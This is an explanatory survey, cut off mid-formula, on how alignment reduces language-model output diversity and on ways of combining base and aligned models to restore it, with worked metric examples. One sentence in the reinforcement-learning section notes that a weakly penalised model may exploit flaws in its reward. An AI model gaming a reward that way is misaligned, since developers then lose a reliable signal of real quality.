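# Combining base and aligned language models to regain diversity while keeping instruction-following

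## Base models, aligned models and the diversity lost between them

Developers train a large language model, a program that continues text, in two rounds. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns from an enormous collection of documents to predict how a text continues. The result is a *base model*, which is fluent and wide-ranging but a poor assistant, because it may continue a question with more questions instead of an answer. The second round trains the model to follow instructions and to answer in ways that people prefer. The result is an *aligned model*, also called an instruct, chat or post-trained model. The familiar chatbots are all aligned models.

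The second round reduces the variety of a model's answers. When sampled ten times on the same open question, a base model gives many different answers, while an aligned model mostly repeats itself. This matters to anyone who brainstorms with a model, simulates survey respondents, or samples many attempts at a problem in the hope that one works. Developers of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) often publish both versions, so a natural idea is to combine them, using the base model for variety and the aligned model for quality and instruction-following. Most direct tests of this idea date from 2025 and 2026, often on models with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

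### Tokens, sampling and temperature

Models read and write *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 entries or more. Given the prompt and everything written so far, the network computes a score, called a *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers, so token *i* with logit $z_i$ gets $P(i) = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. These probabilities form the *next-token distribution*. The program draws one token at random from this distribution (this is *sampling*), appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

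Because each draw is random, one prompt can lead to many answers, and early draws matter most, since everything later has to fit them. *Temperature* is the usual control on this randomness. It divides every logit by a number *T* before the softmax, which amounts to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling:

$$P_T(i) = \frac{P(i)^{1/T}}{\sum_j P(j)^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of *T* = 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged. Near zero, sampling almost always picks the most likely token, and above 1 the distribution flattens towards equal probability for every token in the vocabulary. A second common control, *nucleus* or *top-p* sampling, keeps only the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to, say, 95%.

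### From base to aligned

Alignment usually has up to three stages. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) continues next-token training on example prompts with good answers. *Preference training* uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. The most common method in open models is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which raises the better answer's probability relative to the worse one's. *Reinforcement learning* uses a reward to score answers the model generates, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. It is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when a program can check the answers, as with sums or code.

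Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, describe the training data for Olmo 3 Think, a line of models that learns to reason step by step before answering. The SFT stage used about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models, the DPO stage about 200,000 pairs, and the reinforcement learning stage about 105,000 prompts. The Olmo family is unusually useful here because its developers release a copy of the model after every stage.

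### How much diversity goes, and at which stage

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, measured the loss of diversity in one pair of models. They took open-ended prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, sampled ten answers per prompt and counted the clusters of distinct meaning among them. Llama-3-8B, a base model from Meta, averaged 8.13 clusters, while its aligned version, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged 2.58. A reward model, a separate network that scores answers roughly as a human rater would, gave the base answers an average of 1.28 and the Instruct answers 7.62. The paper also reports that the base model had 3.15 times the diversity and the Instruct model 5.95 times the quality. The quality ratio means little because reward scores have no natural zero, but the Instruct answers clearly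 scored higher.

Newer and larger models show the same pattern. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares the base and Instruct versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Ten base answers to a question fell into 9.26 clusters on average, and ten Instruct answers into 3.58. All ten Instruct answers landed in a single cluster on 28.5% of the questions, against 1% for the base model. The paper clustered answers by shared word pairs rather than by meaning, so these counts are not comparable with the Llama ones. Scale does not seem to help. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared base and instruct models from several families on stories beginning "Once upon a time". Variety of meaning dropped substantially from base to instruct, and the larger instruct models were mostly less varied than the smaller ones.

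The loss of diversity can be measured in a model's next-token probabilities, before any text is generated. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) estimated the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. Alignment cut this number by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of the answer, leaving little choice in how to begin. They also found that a base model narrows similarly once its answer begins with a short phrase in the aligned style, such as "Sure". They hypothesise that alignment mostly steers the model towards narrow paths that the base model already contained.

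Some of the lost diversity had no value because it came from wrong answers. For example, a base model that gets half its programs wrong, each in a different way, scores as diverse. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured how much of the drop in diversity remains when only correct answers are counted. On IFEval, which tests checkable instructions such as length limits, 83% of the drop remained. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, less than 10% remained.

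The best-known evidence on which training stage reduces diversity most points to DPO. In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) tested every stage of OLMo 7B and OLMo 2 7B on 53 story prompts from a Reddit writing forum. Each model wrote 50 stories per prompt. Every story continued the first 20 tokens of a different human story, because base models otherwise tended to produce repetitive text or something other than a story. SFT lowered diversity, DPO lowered it considerably more, and RLVR had little further effect. The difference between SFT and DPO was clearest in how much of the range of human stories the outputs covered. The finished instruct models wrote less diverse stories with the chat template (the fixed formatting around a user's message) than with a plain completion prompt.

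Later work complicates this. On the same OLMo 2 7B, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, measured how hard each of ten answers to a prompt was for a separate base model to predict after seeing the other nine. By that measure, SFT caused the largest loss of diversity, about three quarters of the total on one of their two prompt sets. Karouzos and colleagues measured differences in meaning on Olmo 3 across 15 tasks and found that the stage that removes the most diversity depends on the training line.

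| Model and test | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, AlpacaEval prompts (Khoriaty and colleagues) | −32 | −9 | −1 |
| OLMo 2 7B, NoveltyBench prompts (Khoriaty and colleagues) | −23 | −12 | −2 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think, 15 tasks (Karouzos and colleagues) | −62 | −4 | +4 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, 15 tasks (Karouzos and colleagues) | −38 | −23 | −5 |

*Change in diversity at each stage, in percent of the base model's diversity. The two papers use different measures, so only comparisons along a row are safe.*

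The conflict over OLMo 2 may be smaller than it looks. Stories that start from 50 different human openings cannot show whether a model's own openings have become less varied. Khoriaty and colleagues looked only at the first 100 tokens of each answer, which include the opening tokens, where Yang and colleagues found that alignment had the largest effect. This explanation is a guess, and the tasks also differ.

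The Olmo 3 figures suggest a more general explanation, that the diversity DPO removes depends on how much is left after SFT. The Think line learned from only two teacher models and lost most of its diversity at once. The Instruct line started from Think's SFT model, trained on answers from a wider set of sources, and regained a median 40% of what Think had lost, so DPO had more to remove. Karouzos and colleagues reason that when a model has already collapsed, the better and worse answers in a pair are both close to the answer it is most likely to give, so there is little difference for DPO to widen. Both lines ended with little more than a third of the base model's diversity. Models trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model kept 93%, but they solved only 50 to 61% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, against 93% for Think.

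SFT does not have to narrow a model. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) trained four small instruction-tuned models on real survey answers. Before this training, three of the models repeated answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the human respondents. With enough data, all four came close to the human rate. So DPO is the main cause of lost diversity in the story-writing test, while across models the sharpest loss occurs where the training data are narrowest relative to the range of outputs the model could still produce.

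Alignment also reduces diversity of meaning more than diversity of vocabulary. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared three pairs of base and instruct models on three multiple-choice tests, with five written justifications per question. The share of distinct word pairs rose in three of the nine comparisons (for Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA, from 0.719 to 0.750) and fell in the other six, but the five justifications for a question became more alike in all nine. On CommonsenseQA, the split persisted for two of the three pairs when both versions had chosen the same answer and written justifications of the same length. Karouzos and colleagues found a starker split in story writing, where the lexical score rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

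### Why a higher temperature is a poor remedy

Alignment may act partly like a lower temperature. Cao, Valiant and Liang found in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) that both changes make a model's output less random and make the model fit human text less well. If alignment only lowered the temperature, raising it by the right amount would correct any overconfidence and recover the base model exactly.

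But alignment also changes the ranking of answers, and adjusting the temperature cannot restore the original order. In an invented example, a base model asked for a city to visit gives Boston a probability of 40%, Chicago 35% and Seattle 25% (each a single token, for simplicity). After alignment, Boston has 97%, Seattle 2% and Chicago 0.9%, and the last 0.1% is spread evenly over 100,000 tokens that make no sense here. At *T* = 1.5, Boston drops to 63%, but Seattle gets only 4.7% and Chicago 2.8%, while the nonsense tokens together get 30%. Chicago stays behind Seattle at any temperature. Nucleus sampling at 95%, applied to the aligned distribution, would remove Seattle and Chicago along with the nonsense tokens.

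The nonsense is a general problem because softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, even though grammar and sense rule out nearly the whole vocabulary at most points in a text. In *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) showed that raising the temperature of a simplified model lowers the share of acceptable outputs. Its coverage of the good answers typically improves a little at first, then falls below its level at *T* = 1.

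In most experiments, raising the temperature adds little diversity. Wang and colleagues observe that it mostly changes phrasing and leaves meaning alone. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) tested two DPO models that had also been trained on the World Values Survey, and found that going from *T* = 0 to *T* = 1 barely widened the spread of their simulated answers (from 0.62 to 0.65 on its scale for Qwen 3.5 9B). It did not test temperatures above 1. The best evidence for raising the temperature comes from a much stronger system, GPT-5.6 Sol. On 480 prompts, *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) found that going from 0 to 2 raised the number of distinct solutions in eight samples from 0.67 to 1.15, and the chance that at least one sample was right from 65.6% to 79.4%. Accuracy per answer fell from 62.1% to 55.9%, but the higher temperature is still worth using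 for someone who can check eight answers and keep the best. With Grok 4.3, going from 1 to 1.5 lowered accuracy by 2.3 points with no clear gain in variety.

Verine and colleagues conclude that temperature works well only on a model whose training favoured coverage. Pretraining comes closer to that than alignment does, since its objective penalises a model for giving low probability to text that people wrote. The base model is a better record of the suppressed answers than an aligned model flattened by raising the temperature, but it still misses some of the diversity in its training data. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, found that OLMo, sampled without truncation, produced about 12% fewer distinguishable short continuations than its training data contain.

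### Where the two models can be combined

One way to combine the two models is through their next-token probabilities. At every step both models read the same text, and a rule either blends their distributions or picks one model to supply the token. Blending requires both models' logits, or at least their probabilities, and a shared vocabulary so that the scores refer to the same tokens. A base model and its aligned version normally share a vocabulary. Wang and colleagues point out that a rule that picks a model based only on the kind of word that comes next can work without logits. Both blending and picking require two models to be available throughout generation, and Peeperkorn and colleagues name the extra computation as a limitation of their method.

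Combining models at the level of text requires much less access to them. One model writes an opening or a draft, and the other continues or revises it. Each only has to accept and return text, so the two can have different vocabularies or be available only through different companies' interfaces. Both still have to run, but they can run one at a time.

The last option is to merge the weights, by averaging the parameters of the two models or by copying some layers from one into the other. This requires the full weights of both models and a common architecture, which rules out models available only through a company's interface. Merging happens once, in advance, and the result takes no more compute to run than any single model of its size. However, changing the balance between base and aligned means building another model.

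## How diversity, quality and the trade-off between them are measured

Every method of combining a base model with an aligned one has a setting that moves the result towards one or the other. Judging a method therefore requires measuring diversity and quality at many settings and comparing the resulting curves. Researchers define both in several ways, and the choice of definition can reverse the ranking of methods.

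### One prompt or many

Measured diversity depends on which outputs are compared. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. For per-prompt diversity, they scored each set of 16 and averaged the 500 scores. For diversity across prompts, they took one answer per prompt and scored those 500 texts as a single set. A model that always gives the same answer to a given prompt has no per-prompt diversity, but its answers to different prompts can still vary a good deal. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human preferences substantially lowered per-prompt diversity. It lowered diversity across prompts less, and only on some measures.

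Most work on combined models concerns per-prompt diversity. Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka chose it in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) because it matters more for uses such as story generation.

### Measures of wording

The simplest measures count *n-grams*, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens. *Distinct-n* is the number of different n-grams in a set of answers divided by the total number. Long texts repeat common words, so the measure favours short answers. *Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams* (EAD) is meant to correct this. It divides the number of different n-grams, *D*, by the number that random drawing would produce on average:

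$$\text{EAD} = \frac{D}{V\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{V}\right)^{N}\right)}$$

Here *N* is the total number of n-grams in the set and *V* the number of possible ones.

*Self-BLEU* measures how much the answers to the same prompt overlap. It is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many of a text's n-grams also occur in reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each answer against the others as references and averages the results, so a high value means low diversity.

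None of these measures can distinguish a paraphrase from a new idea. For example, "Go to Boston" shares more words with "Go to Seattle" than with "Why not spend a few days in Boston?", even though only the latter gives the same advice.

### Measures of meaning

A sentence-embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. *Embedding distance* is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, averaged over all pairs of answers. It depends on what the embedding model treats as similar, and it becomes less sensitive as variety grows. For example, if a large sample divides evenly among completely dissimilar kinds of answer, the average distance is 0.5 for two kinds, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight.

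Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that doubles at each of those steps. It starts from a table *K* of the similarities between all *n* answers, with 1 for identical answers and 0 for completely different ones. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$ add up to one (they have nothing to do with the mixing weight λ), and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

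In the simplest case, where answers are either identical or completely different, the eigenvalues are the shares of each kind of answer. Ten answers split evenly between Boston and Seattle score 2, and nine Bostons with one Seattle score 1.38. The *Vendi Score* is thus an effective number of different answers. Faults in its similarity function affect the score, and Friedman and Dieng advise using it alongside a quality measure. The standard version gives rare answers little weight. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) describes variants that are more sensitive to rare items and others more sensitive to duplicates.

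*Semantic entropy* is the entropy of groups of answers that imply one another, as judged by a model trained to recognise implication. Each group's probability is the sum of the probabilities the language model gave to the answers in it. For ten answers, the score runs from 0 to log 10, about 2.3. Because longer texts nearly always have lower probabilities, one short answer can outweigh several long ones unless the calculation corrects for length.

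### NoveltyBench

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two answers as different if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as one. The benchmark has 100 hand-written prompts, such as "Tell me a riddle", and 1,000 from WildChat.

The team labelled 1,000 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a small classifier on them. A program then takes the answers in order and compares each with a random member of every group found so far. If the classifier finds no match, the answer starts a new group. The number of groups is the *distinct* score. This procedure produced the scores of 8.13 for Llama-3-8B and 2.58 for its Instruct version. On 100 further pairs, the classifier agreed with the human labels 79% of the time according to the main text and 71% according to the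 appendix. At either rate, the count for a single prompt is rough, and averages over many prompts are more reliable.

A count of groups takes no account of quality. Of the 20 models in the paper, the tiny Llama-3.2-1B had the most distinct answers, 6.74 out of ten. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a *utility* score. It imagines a user who, after each answer, asks for another with probability *p* = 0.8:

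$$U = \frac{n_1 u_1 + p\, n_2 u_2 + p^2 n_3 u_3 + \dots}{1 + p + p^2 + \dots}$$

Both sums have one term per answer. $u_i$ is the quality of answer *i* on a scale from 1 to 10, and $n_i$ is 1 if the answer starts a new group and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. Suppose a model gives three answers with qualities 8, 8 and 5, and the second repeats the first. Its utility is (8 + 0 + 0.64 × 5) / 2.44, or 4.6. Three different answers of quality 5 would score 5.0. Llama-3.2-1B scores 2.81, while Gemma-2-2b, with 5.66 distinct answers, scores 4.63, the highest in the paper.

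The benchmark is based on the assumption that users want varied answers, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that for a question like "What's the best car to get in 2023?" a user may prefer the same recommendation every time.

### Whether the measures match human judgement

Two of these papers cite Guy Tevet and Jonathan Berant's 2021 comparison of diversity measures with human ratings for nearly opposite conclusions. Kirk and colleagues cite it as evidence that n-gram and embedding measures align well with human judgement, and Zhang and colleagues as evidence that existing measures often correlate poorly with human judgement. Khoriaty and colleagues also point out that in one of the comparison's datasets, the low-diversity sets are paraphrases of unusually dramatic endings, which are harder for a base model to predict than ordinary varied ones. This distorts the results for any measure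 based on predictability.

The choice of diversity measure may matter less for ranking methods than for comparing individual outputs. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared n-gram measures, embedding measures and a language-model judge across five generation methods, and all of them led to the same conclusions about which methods were more diverse. The measures agreed less on individual outputs. The n-gram measures were close to their maximum once the judge's score reached 2 or 3 out of 5, while embedding distance kept rising. N-gram measures are therefore weakest at separating methods that are already fairly diverse.

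Human raters also seem to judge bad texts as less diverse. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), three people rated each set of five stories, and one method did relatively worse on diversity in their ratings than on the automatic measure. The paper suggests that the method's poorer stories lowered the ratings. Wang and colleagues built this penalty into their instructions by telling raters that if one set of answers was too garbled to judge, they had to pick the other as more diverse.

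### Measures of quality

A reward model scores one answer at a time, so ten copies of a good answer get the same average score as ten different, equally good answers. This is acceptable if diversity is measured separately.

*Perplexity* measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For an answer of *m* tokens to prompt *x*, scored by the aligned model, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log P_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

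and lower counts as better. Wang and colleagues use it as a sign of fluency and instruction-following. But it equally measures how closely a text resembles what the aligned model would have written. For a one-token answer, perplexity is simply one divided by the probability. In the invented example of cities to visit, where the aligned model gave Boston 97%, Seattle 2% and Chicago 0.9%, the perplexities are 1.03, 50 and 111, although Seattle and Chicago are perfectly good suggestions. The measure treats the answers that alignment suppressed as bad ones. It therefore exaggerates the quality that a mixture gives up when it restores them.

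Low perplexity can also accompany a loss of variety. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) describes two text generators whose output had lower perplexity than human text. As they took more sampling steps, their output moved further from the distribution of human text, and one generator's samples became much more alike.

*Reference metrics* compare an output with a text that a person wrote. Sumita and colleagues use COMET for translations and BERTScore for summaries, which both use neural networks to compare meaning. They do not use them for stories, because a good story need not resemble one particular reference. The approach works better with many references. Peeperkorn and colleagues compared generated stories with 2,650 human-written ones in an embedding space. They measured quality by *precision*, the share of generated stories that fall in the region the human stories occupy, and diversity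 by *recall*, the share of human stories that fall in the region the generated stories occupy. Both measures need large samples, so the team calculated them over all prompts together.

None of these scores measures whether an answer did what the prompt asked. *IFEval*, from *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), measures this with about 500 prompts and 25 types of instruction that a program can verify, such as "write in more than 400 words". According to the *Sabiá-3 Technical Report* (2024), strict scoring requires exact compliance with every instruction in a prompt. Loose scoring allows small deviations, such as bold type around a required closing phrase. Results may give the share of prompts whose instructions were all followed, or the share of individual instructions followed.

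A well-written 300-word reply can score highly on a reward model but fail a test for a 400-word minimum, which 401 words of nonsense would pass. Training can also affect answer quality and instruction-following differently. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compared ways of selecting a smaller, better set of training examples. The selected sets improved results on knowledge and answer quality, but training on all the data remained better for IFEval. A mixture of base and aligned models may therefore keep its reward score but lose some instruction-following ability, which only a test like IFEval would reveal.

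### The frontier and its area

One setting *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both diversity and quality and better on one of them. The settings that nothing dominates form the frontier. Here are three invented settings of one method, with both scores scaled to run from 0 to 1:

```
diversity
 0.7 |           B
 0.6 |
 0.5 |
 0.4 |         C
 0.3 |
 0.2 |                 A
 0.1 |
   0 +--------------------
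     0        0.5       1.0   quality
```

Suppose three systems are scored on quality and diversity. A has quality 0.9 and diversity 0.2, B has 0.6 and 0.7, and C has 0.5 and 0.4. B dominates C because it scores higher on both, so there is no reason to choose C on these measures. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so both are on the Pareto frontier, and the choice between them depends on the task.

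*Hypervolume* summarizes the frontier as one number, the area of the region that at least one setting dominates, measured from a reference point. With the reference at (0, 0), A covers a rectangle of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and B covers one of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. They overlap in 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the hypervolume is 0.18 + 0.42 − 0.12 = 0.48. C adds no area because its rectangle lies within the region A and B already cover.

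Wang and colleagues call their version *Coverage*. It is the area under the straight lines joining a method's settings, so it includes the space between A and B. If the line runs level from the left edge to B and stops at A, the area is 0.555. Taken literally, their formula also includes dominated settings such as C, which would reduce the area to 0.39.

Wang and colleagues scale the quality axis so that the base model scores 0 and the aligned model scores 1, both at *T* = 1, and they discard settings outside that range. This removes useless settings, but also any that beat the aligned model on quality.

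Their other indicator, *Dominance*, compares methods directly. It pools the settings of all methods, finds the common frontier and divides it among them. Along each axis, a frontier setting gets the stretch up to the midpoints between it and its neighbours. Dominance is the harmonic mean of a method's shares on the two axes. Suppose a rival method has a single setting, D, with quality 0.8 and diversity 0.5. D covers an area of only 0.40, but it lies between A and B on the common frontier and gets half of it on both axes, so the method's Dominance is 50%.

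A method's dominance depends on which other methods are in the comparison. In Wang and colleagues' NoveltyBench results, their best switching rule accounts for 39.9% of the frontier when it is the only one of their rules included, and 14.3% when six of their other rules are added.

### Hard cases

Gibberish can score almost perfectly on measures of diverse wording. Ten answers of 100 tokens each, drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, contain about 995 different tokens out of 1,000, so distinct-1 is 0.995. EAD is about 1, a perfect score, because its standard is uniform random drawing. Something similar happens in real comparisons. Averaged over three tasks, the aligned model at varying temperatures held 49.0% of the frontier on wording measures but 29.2% on meaning measures. Wang and colleagues attribute its lead on wording to long, low-quality text at high temperatures.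 Switching between the base and aligned models at random also does much better on wording than on meaning.

Rankings by embedding distance can also reverse when the measure accounts for quality. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, sampled 32 programs for each of 108 loosely specified tasks. By embedding distance, preference-tuned models were less diverse than base models by 2.29 standard deviations. The team then used a measure that gives no credit for differences between two broken programs and treats two working programs as the same if they produce the same outputs. By this measure, the preference-tuned models were more diverse by 1.29 standard deviations. Compared with SFT models, they produced more duplicates among their working programs, but also enough additional working programs to make up for it.

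That measure also has a weakness, because it counts a working program and a broken one as different from each other. A set of 16 broken programs and 16 identical working ones therefore scores 0.52, while 32 identical working ones score 0. This could explain part of the reversal. However, for creative writing, Shypula and colleagues used a formula without this problem, and the preference-tuned models scored higher there too.

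On the Olmo 2 pair, Wang and colleagues compared their method with Nudging, in which the base model writes and the aligned model supplies selected tokens. Nudging covered a larger area (Coverage of 0.281 against 0.236) but held much less of the frontier (Dominance of 5.5% against 44.0%). A method can get this result if it does decently across the whole trade-off but is almost never the best. The frontier is the better guide for someone who knows which balance they want, since they need only one good setting.

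Whether a method improves the trade-off can depend on how diversity is measured. Sumita and colleagues built merged models from layers of Qwen 2.5 and its aligned version. On translation, the merged models had a clearly larger hypervolume than the base model at varying temperatures when diversity was measured by wording. When it was measured by embedding distance, the two were level (11.53 against 11.99 thousandths, within the margin of error). The method of Wang and colleagues shows a similar split on long stories. It has the largest Coverage for diversity of wording, but Nudging has a larger Coverage for diversity of meaning (0.194 against 0.174). This split isn't visible in their overall average, which ranks their own method first.

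### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison should cover the full range of each method's control parameter. Comparing one setting from each method is conclusive only if one setting dominates the other. Otherwise, both may lie on the same trade-off curve. The methods should also have similar numbers of settings, because an extra setting can enlarge a hypervolume but never shrink it. Sumita and colleagues tried 31 merged models for LLaMA 2 but only 11 temperatures for each original model, which gives the merged models a small advantage.

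The aligned model needs to be tested at a range of temperatures, since raising the temperature doesn't require loading a second model. Beating the aligned model only at *T* = 1 is not enough to justify using a mixture. The base model should be tested at the same range of temperatures, because at lower temperatures it may already balance diversity and quality well.

An aligned model should also be prompted with its chat template, and a base model with text that it can naturally continue. In their story test, Peeperkorn and colleagues gave both models the same premise and opening, but the base model's prompt had "The story is as follows:" where the aligned model's chat prompt had "Write a story". Leaving out the template can make the aligned model look more diverse and less capable than it is in normal use. Sumita and colleagues used no chat templates, and their aligned Qwen 2.5 scored below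 its base model on quality.

Finally, the systems being compared should match in the number and length of their answers. A count of distinct answers cannot exceed the number sampled. Mixtures with a large share of base-model tokens also tend to end their answers early, which can raise their distinct-n score without adding new ideas.

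## Averaging the two models' next-token probabilities

The most direct way to combine a base model with its aligned version is to average their next-token distributions at every step and sample from the average. The two common types of average give different results when the models assign different probabilities to a token.

The *arithmetic average* adds the two probabilities of each token *i* in proportion to the mixing weight λ:

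$$P_{\text{arith}}(i) = (1-\lambda)\,P_{\text{base}}(i) + \lambda\,P_{\text{aligned}}(i)$$

The *geometric average* multiplies powers of them and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$P_{\text{geo}}(i) = \frac{P_{\text{base}}(i)^{1-\lambda}\,P_{\text{aligned}}(i)^{\lambda}}{\sum_j P_{\text{base}}(j)^{1-\lambda}\,P_{\text{aligned}}(j)^{\lambda}}$$

A logit is the logarithm of a probability plus a constant that is the same for every token, so averaging the two models' logits and applying the softmax gives the geometric average. Both formulas give the base model at λ = 0 and the aligned model at λ = 1.

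### Four tokens, two averages

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, of which A, B and C are good continuations and the fourth makes no sense. At λ = 0.5, the geometric average for each token is the square root of the product of the two models' probabilities. This is √(0.40 × 0.97) = 0.623 for A, 0.077 for B, 0.044 for C and 0.003 for the fourth token. Dividing each value by their sum, 0.748, gives the combined probabilities.

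| Token | Base | Aligned | Arithmetic, λ = 0.5 | Geometric, λ = 0.5 | Geometric, λ = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 97% | 68.5% | 83.3% | 72.1% |
| B | 30% | 2% | 16.0% | 10.4% | 16.5% |
| C | 20% | 0.99% | 10.5% | 5.9% | 10.0% |
| Nonsense | 10% | 0.01% | 5.0% | 0.4% | 1.4% |

The arithmetic average leaves the nonsense token at 5%. If every step of a 100-token answer were like this one, over 99% of answers would contain some nonsense, against about 35% with the geometric average. These figures overstate the risk, because real text has many steps at which both models are nearly certain, but they show how a few percent per token adds up over an answer.

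At λ = 0.5, the geometric average also restores less of the probability of B and C, partly because the same λ has a different effect in each formula. At λ = 0.33, the geometric average gives B and C together 26.5%, the same as the arithmetic average at λ = 0.5, but it gives the nonsense 1.4% instead of 5%.

The geometric average does better here because alignment reduced the probability of the nonsense by a factor of 1,000, but reduced B and C only by factors of 15 and 20. If alignment had also reduced C a thousandfold, the geometric average would scale the base probabilities of C and the nonsense by the same factor. The arithmetic average leaves every token, good or bad, with at least 1 − λ of its base probability. So the geometric average is better if alignment's strongest reductions fall mostly on bad tokens, while the arithmetic average is safer for good answers that alignment has nearly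 eliminated.

*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the arithmetic average to a union and the geometric average to an intersection. The arithmetic average covers tokens that either model gives significant probability, while the geometric average covers only those that both do. The geometric average can therefore be narrower than either model. For example, if the base model splits its probability between Boston and Chicago, and the aligned model between Boston and Seattle, the geometric average puts nearly all its probability on Boston.

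Sampling the aligned model at a temperature *T* above 1 is a special case of geometric averaging, in which the other distribution is uniform over the vocabulary and λ = 1/*T*. Mixing in the base model replaces that uniform distribution with one that already favors grammatical, sensible text. It can also change how the answers rank, which temperature cannot. In the earlier example of cities to visit, alignment had moved Seattle ahead of Chicago. Geometric averaging puts Chicago back ahead of Seattle when λ is below about 0.3, and arithmetic averaging does so when λ is below about 0.9.

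### Arithmetic averaging by random choice

Sampling from an arithmetic average does not require running both models at every step. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* that a program can pick one model at random for each token, the aligned one with probability λ, and sample from that model alone. The chance of sampling token *i* is then (1 − λ) times its base probability plus λ times its aligned probability, which is the arithmetic average.

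A language model stores intermediate results for the text it has processed, so a model that was skipped for several tokens lacks the results for those tokens. Fu and colleagues have it process all the missing tokens in one pass when it is next chosen, which takes about as long as generating a single token. In their test of two small Qwen chat models on an H100 graphics processor, running both models one after the other produced 32.7 tokens a second, while choosing one at random produced 58.3, close to the 63.7 of a single model. Accuracy on GSM8K was practically the same (83.1% with both models, 83.0% with random choice). Across their combinations of two or three models, random choice was 1.78 to 2.68 times as fast as running every model in turn.

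The shortcut works only when the program samples from the full average. Taking the average's most likely token requires both models' distributions, and so does using nucleus sampling to cut off its unlikely tokens. Even with the shortcut, both models have to stay in memory.

Fu and colleagues combined chat models and measured accuracy, so their results don't show how averaging affects diversity. One of Wang and colleagues' baselines is very close to arithmetic averaging of a base-aligned pair. It switches between the two models at random, though only at word boundaries. On NoveltyBench, its Coverage (the area under the trade-off curve) was 0.451, compared with 0.200 for the aligned model at varying temperatures and 0.474 for the best of their designed switching rules. By this measure, randomly mixing in the base model gives most of the improvement over varying the temperature, and choosing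 where to switch adds little.

Wang and colleagues write that the gains from random switching are almost entirely in wording, and note that it made up none of the frontier when they measured diversity by semantic entropy. Their Coverage figures do not fully support this. Averaged over the measures of diversity in meaning, random switching scored 0.409, against 0.128 for the aligned model and 0.452 for the best rule. It seems to do fairly well across the whole range without often being the best choice at any point.

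### Why geometric averaging resembles retraining

The geometric average can be justified theoretically from the way developers train aligned models. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) derived it in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* and named the resulting method *DeRa*. They wanted to adjust how strongly a model is aligned without retraining it.

Reinforcement learning from human preferences usually has two goals that pull against each other. The model should earn a high reward, and it should stay close to the *reference model* from which training started. For a prompt *x* and possible answers *y*, training looks for the distribution π that maximises

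$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here *r* is the reward and KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average of $\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$ over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. β controls the strength of the penalty for diverging from the reference. The model barely changes if β is too high, but it may exploit flaws in the reward and lose coherence if β is too low.

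The best possible π has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*_{\beta}(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

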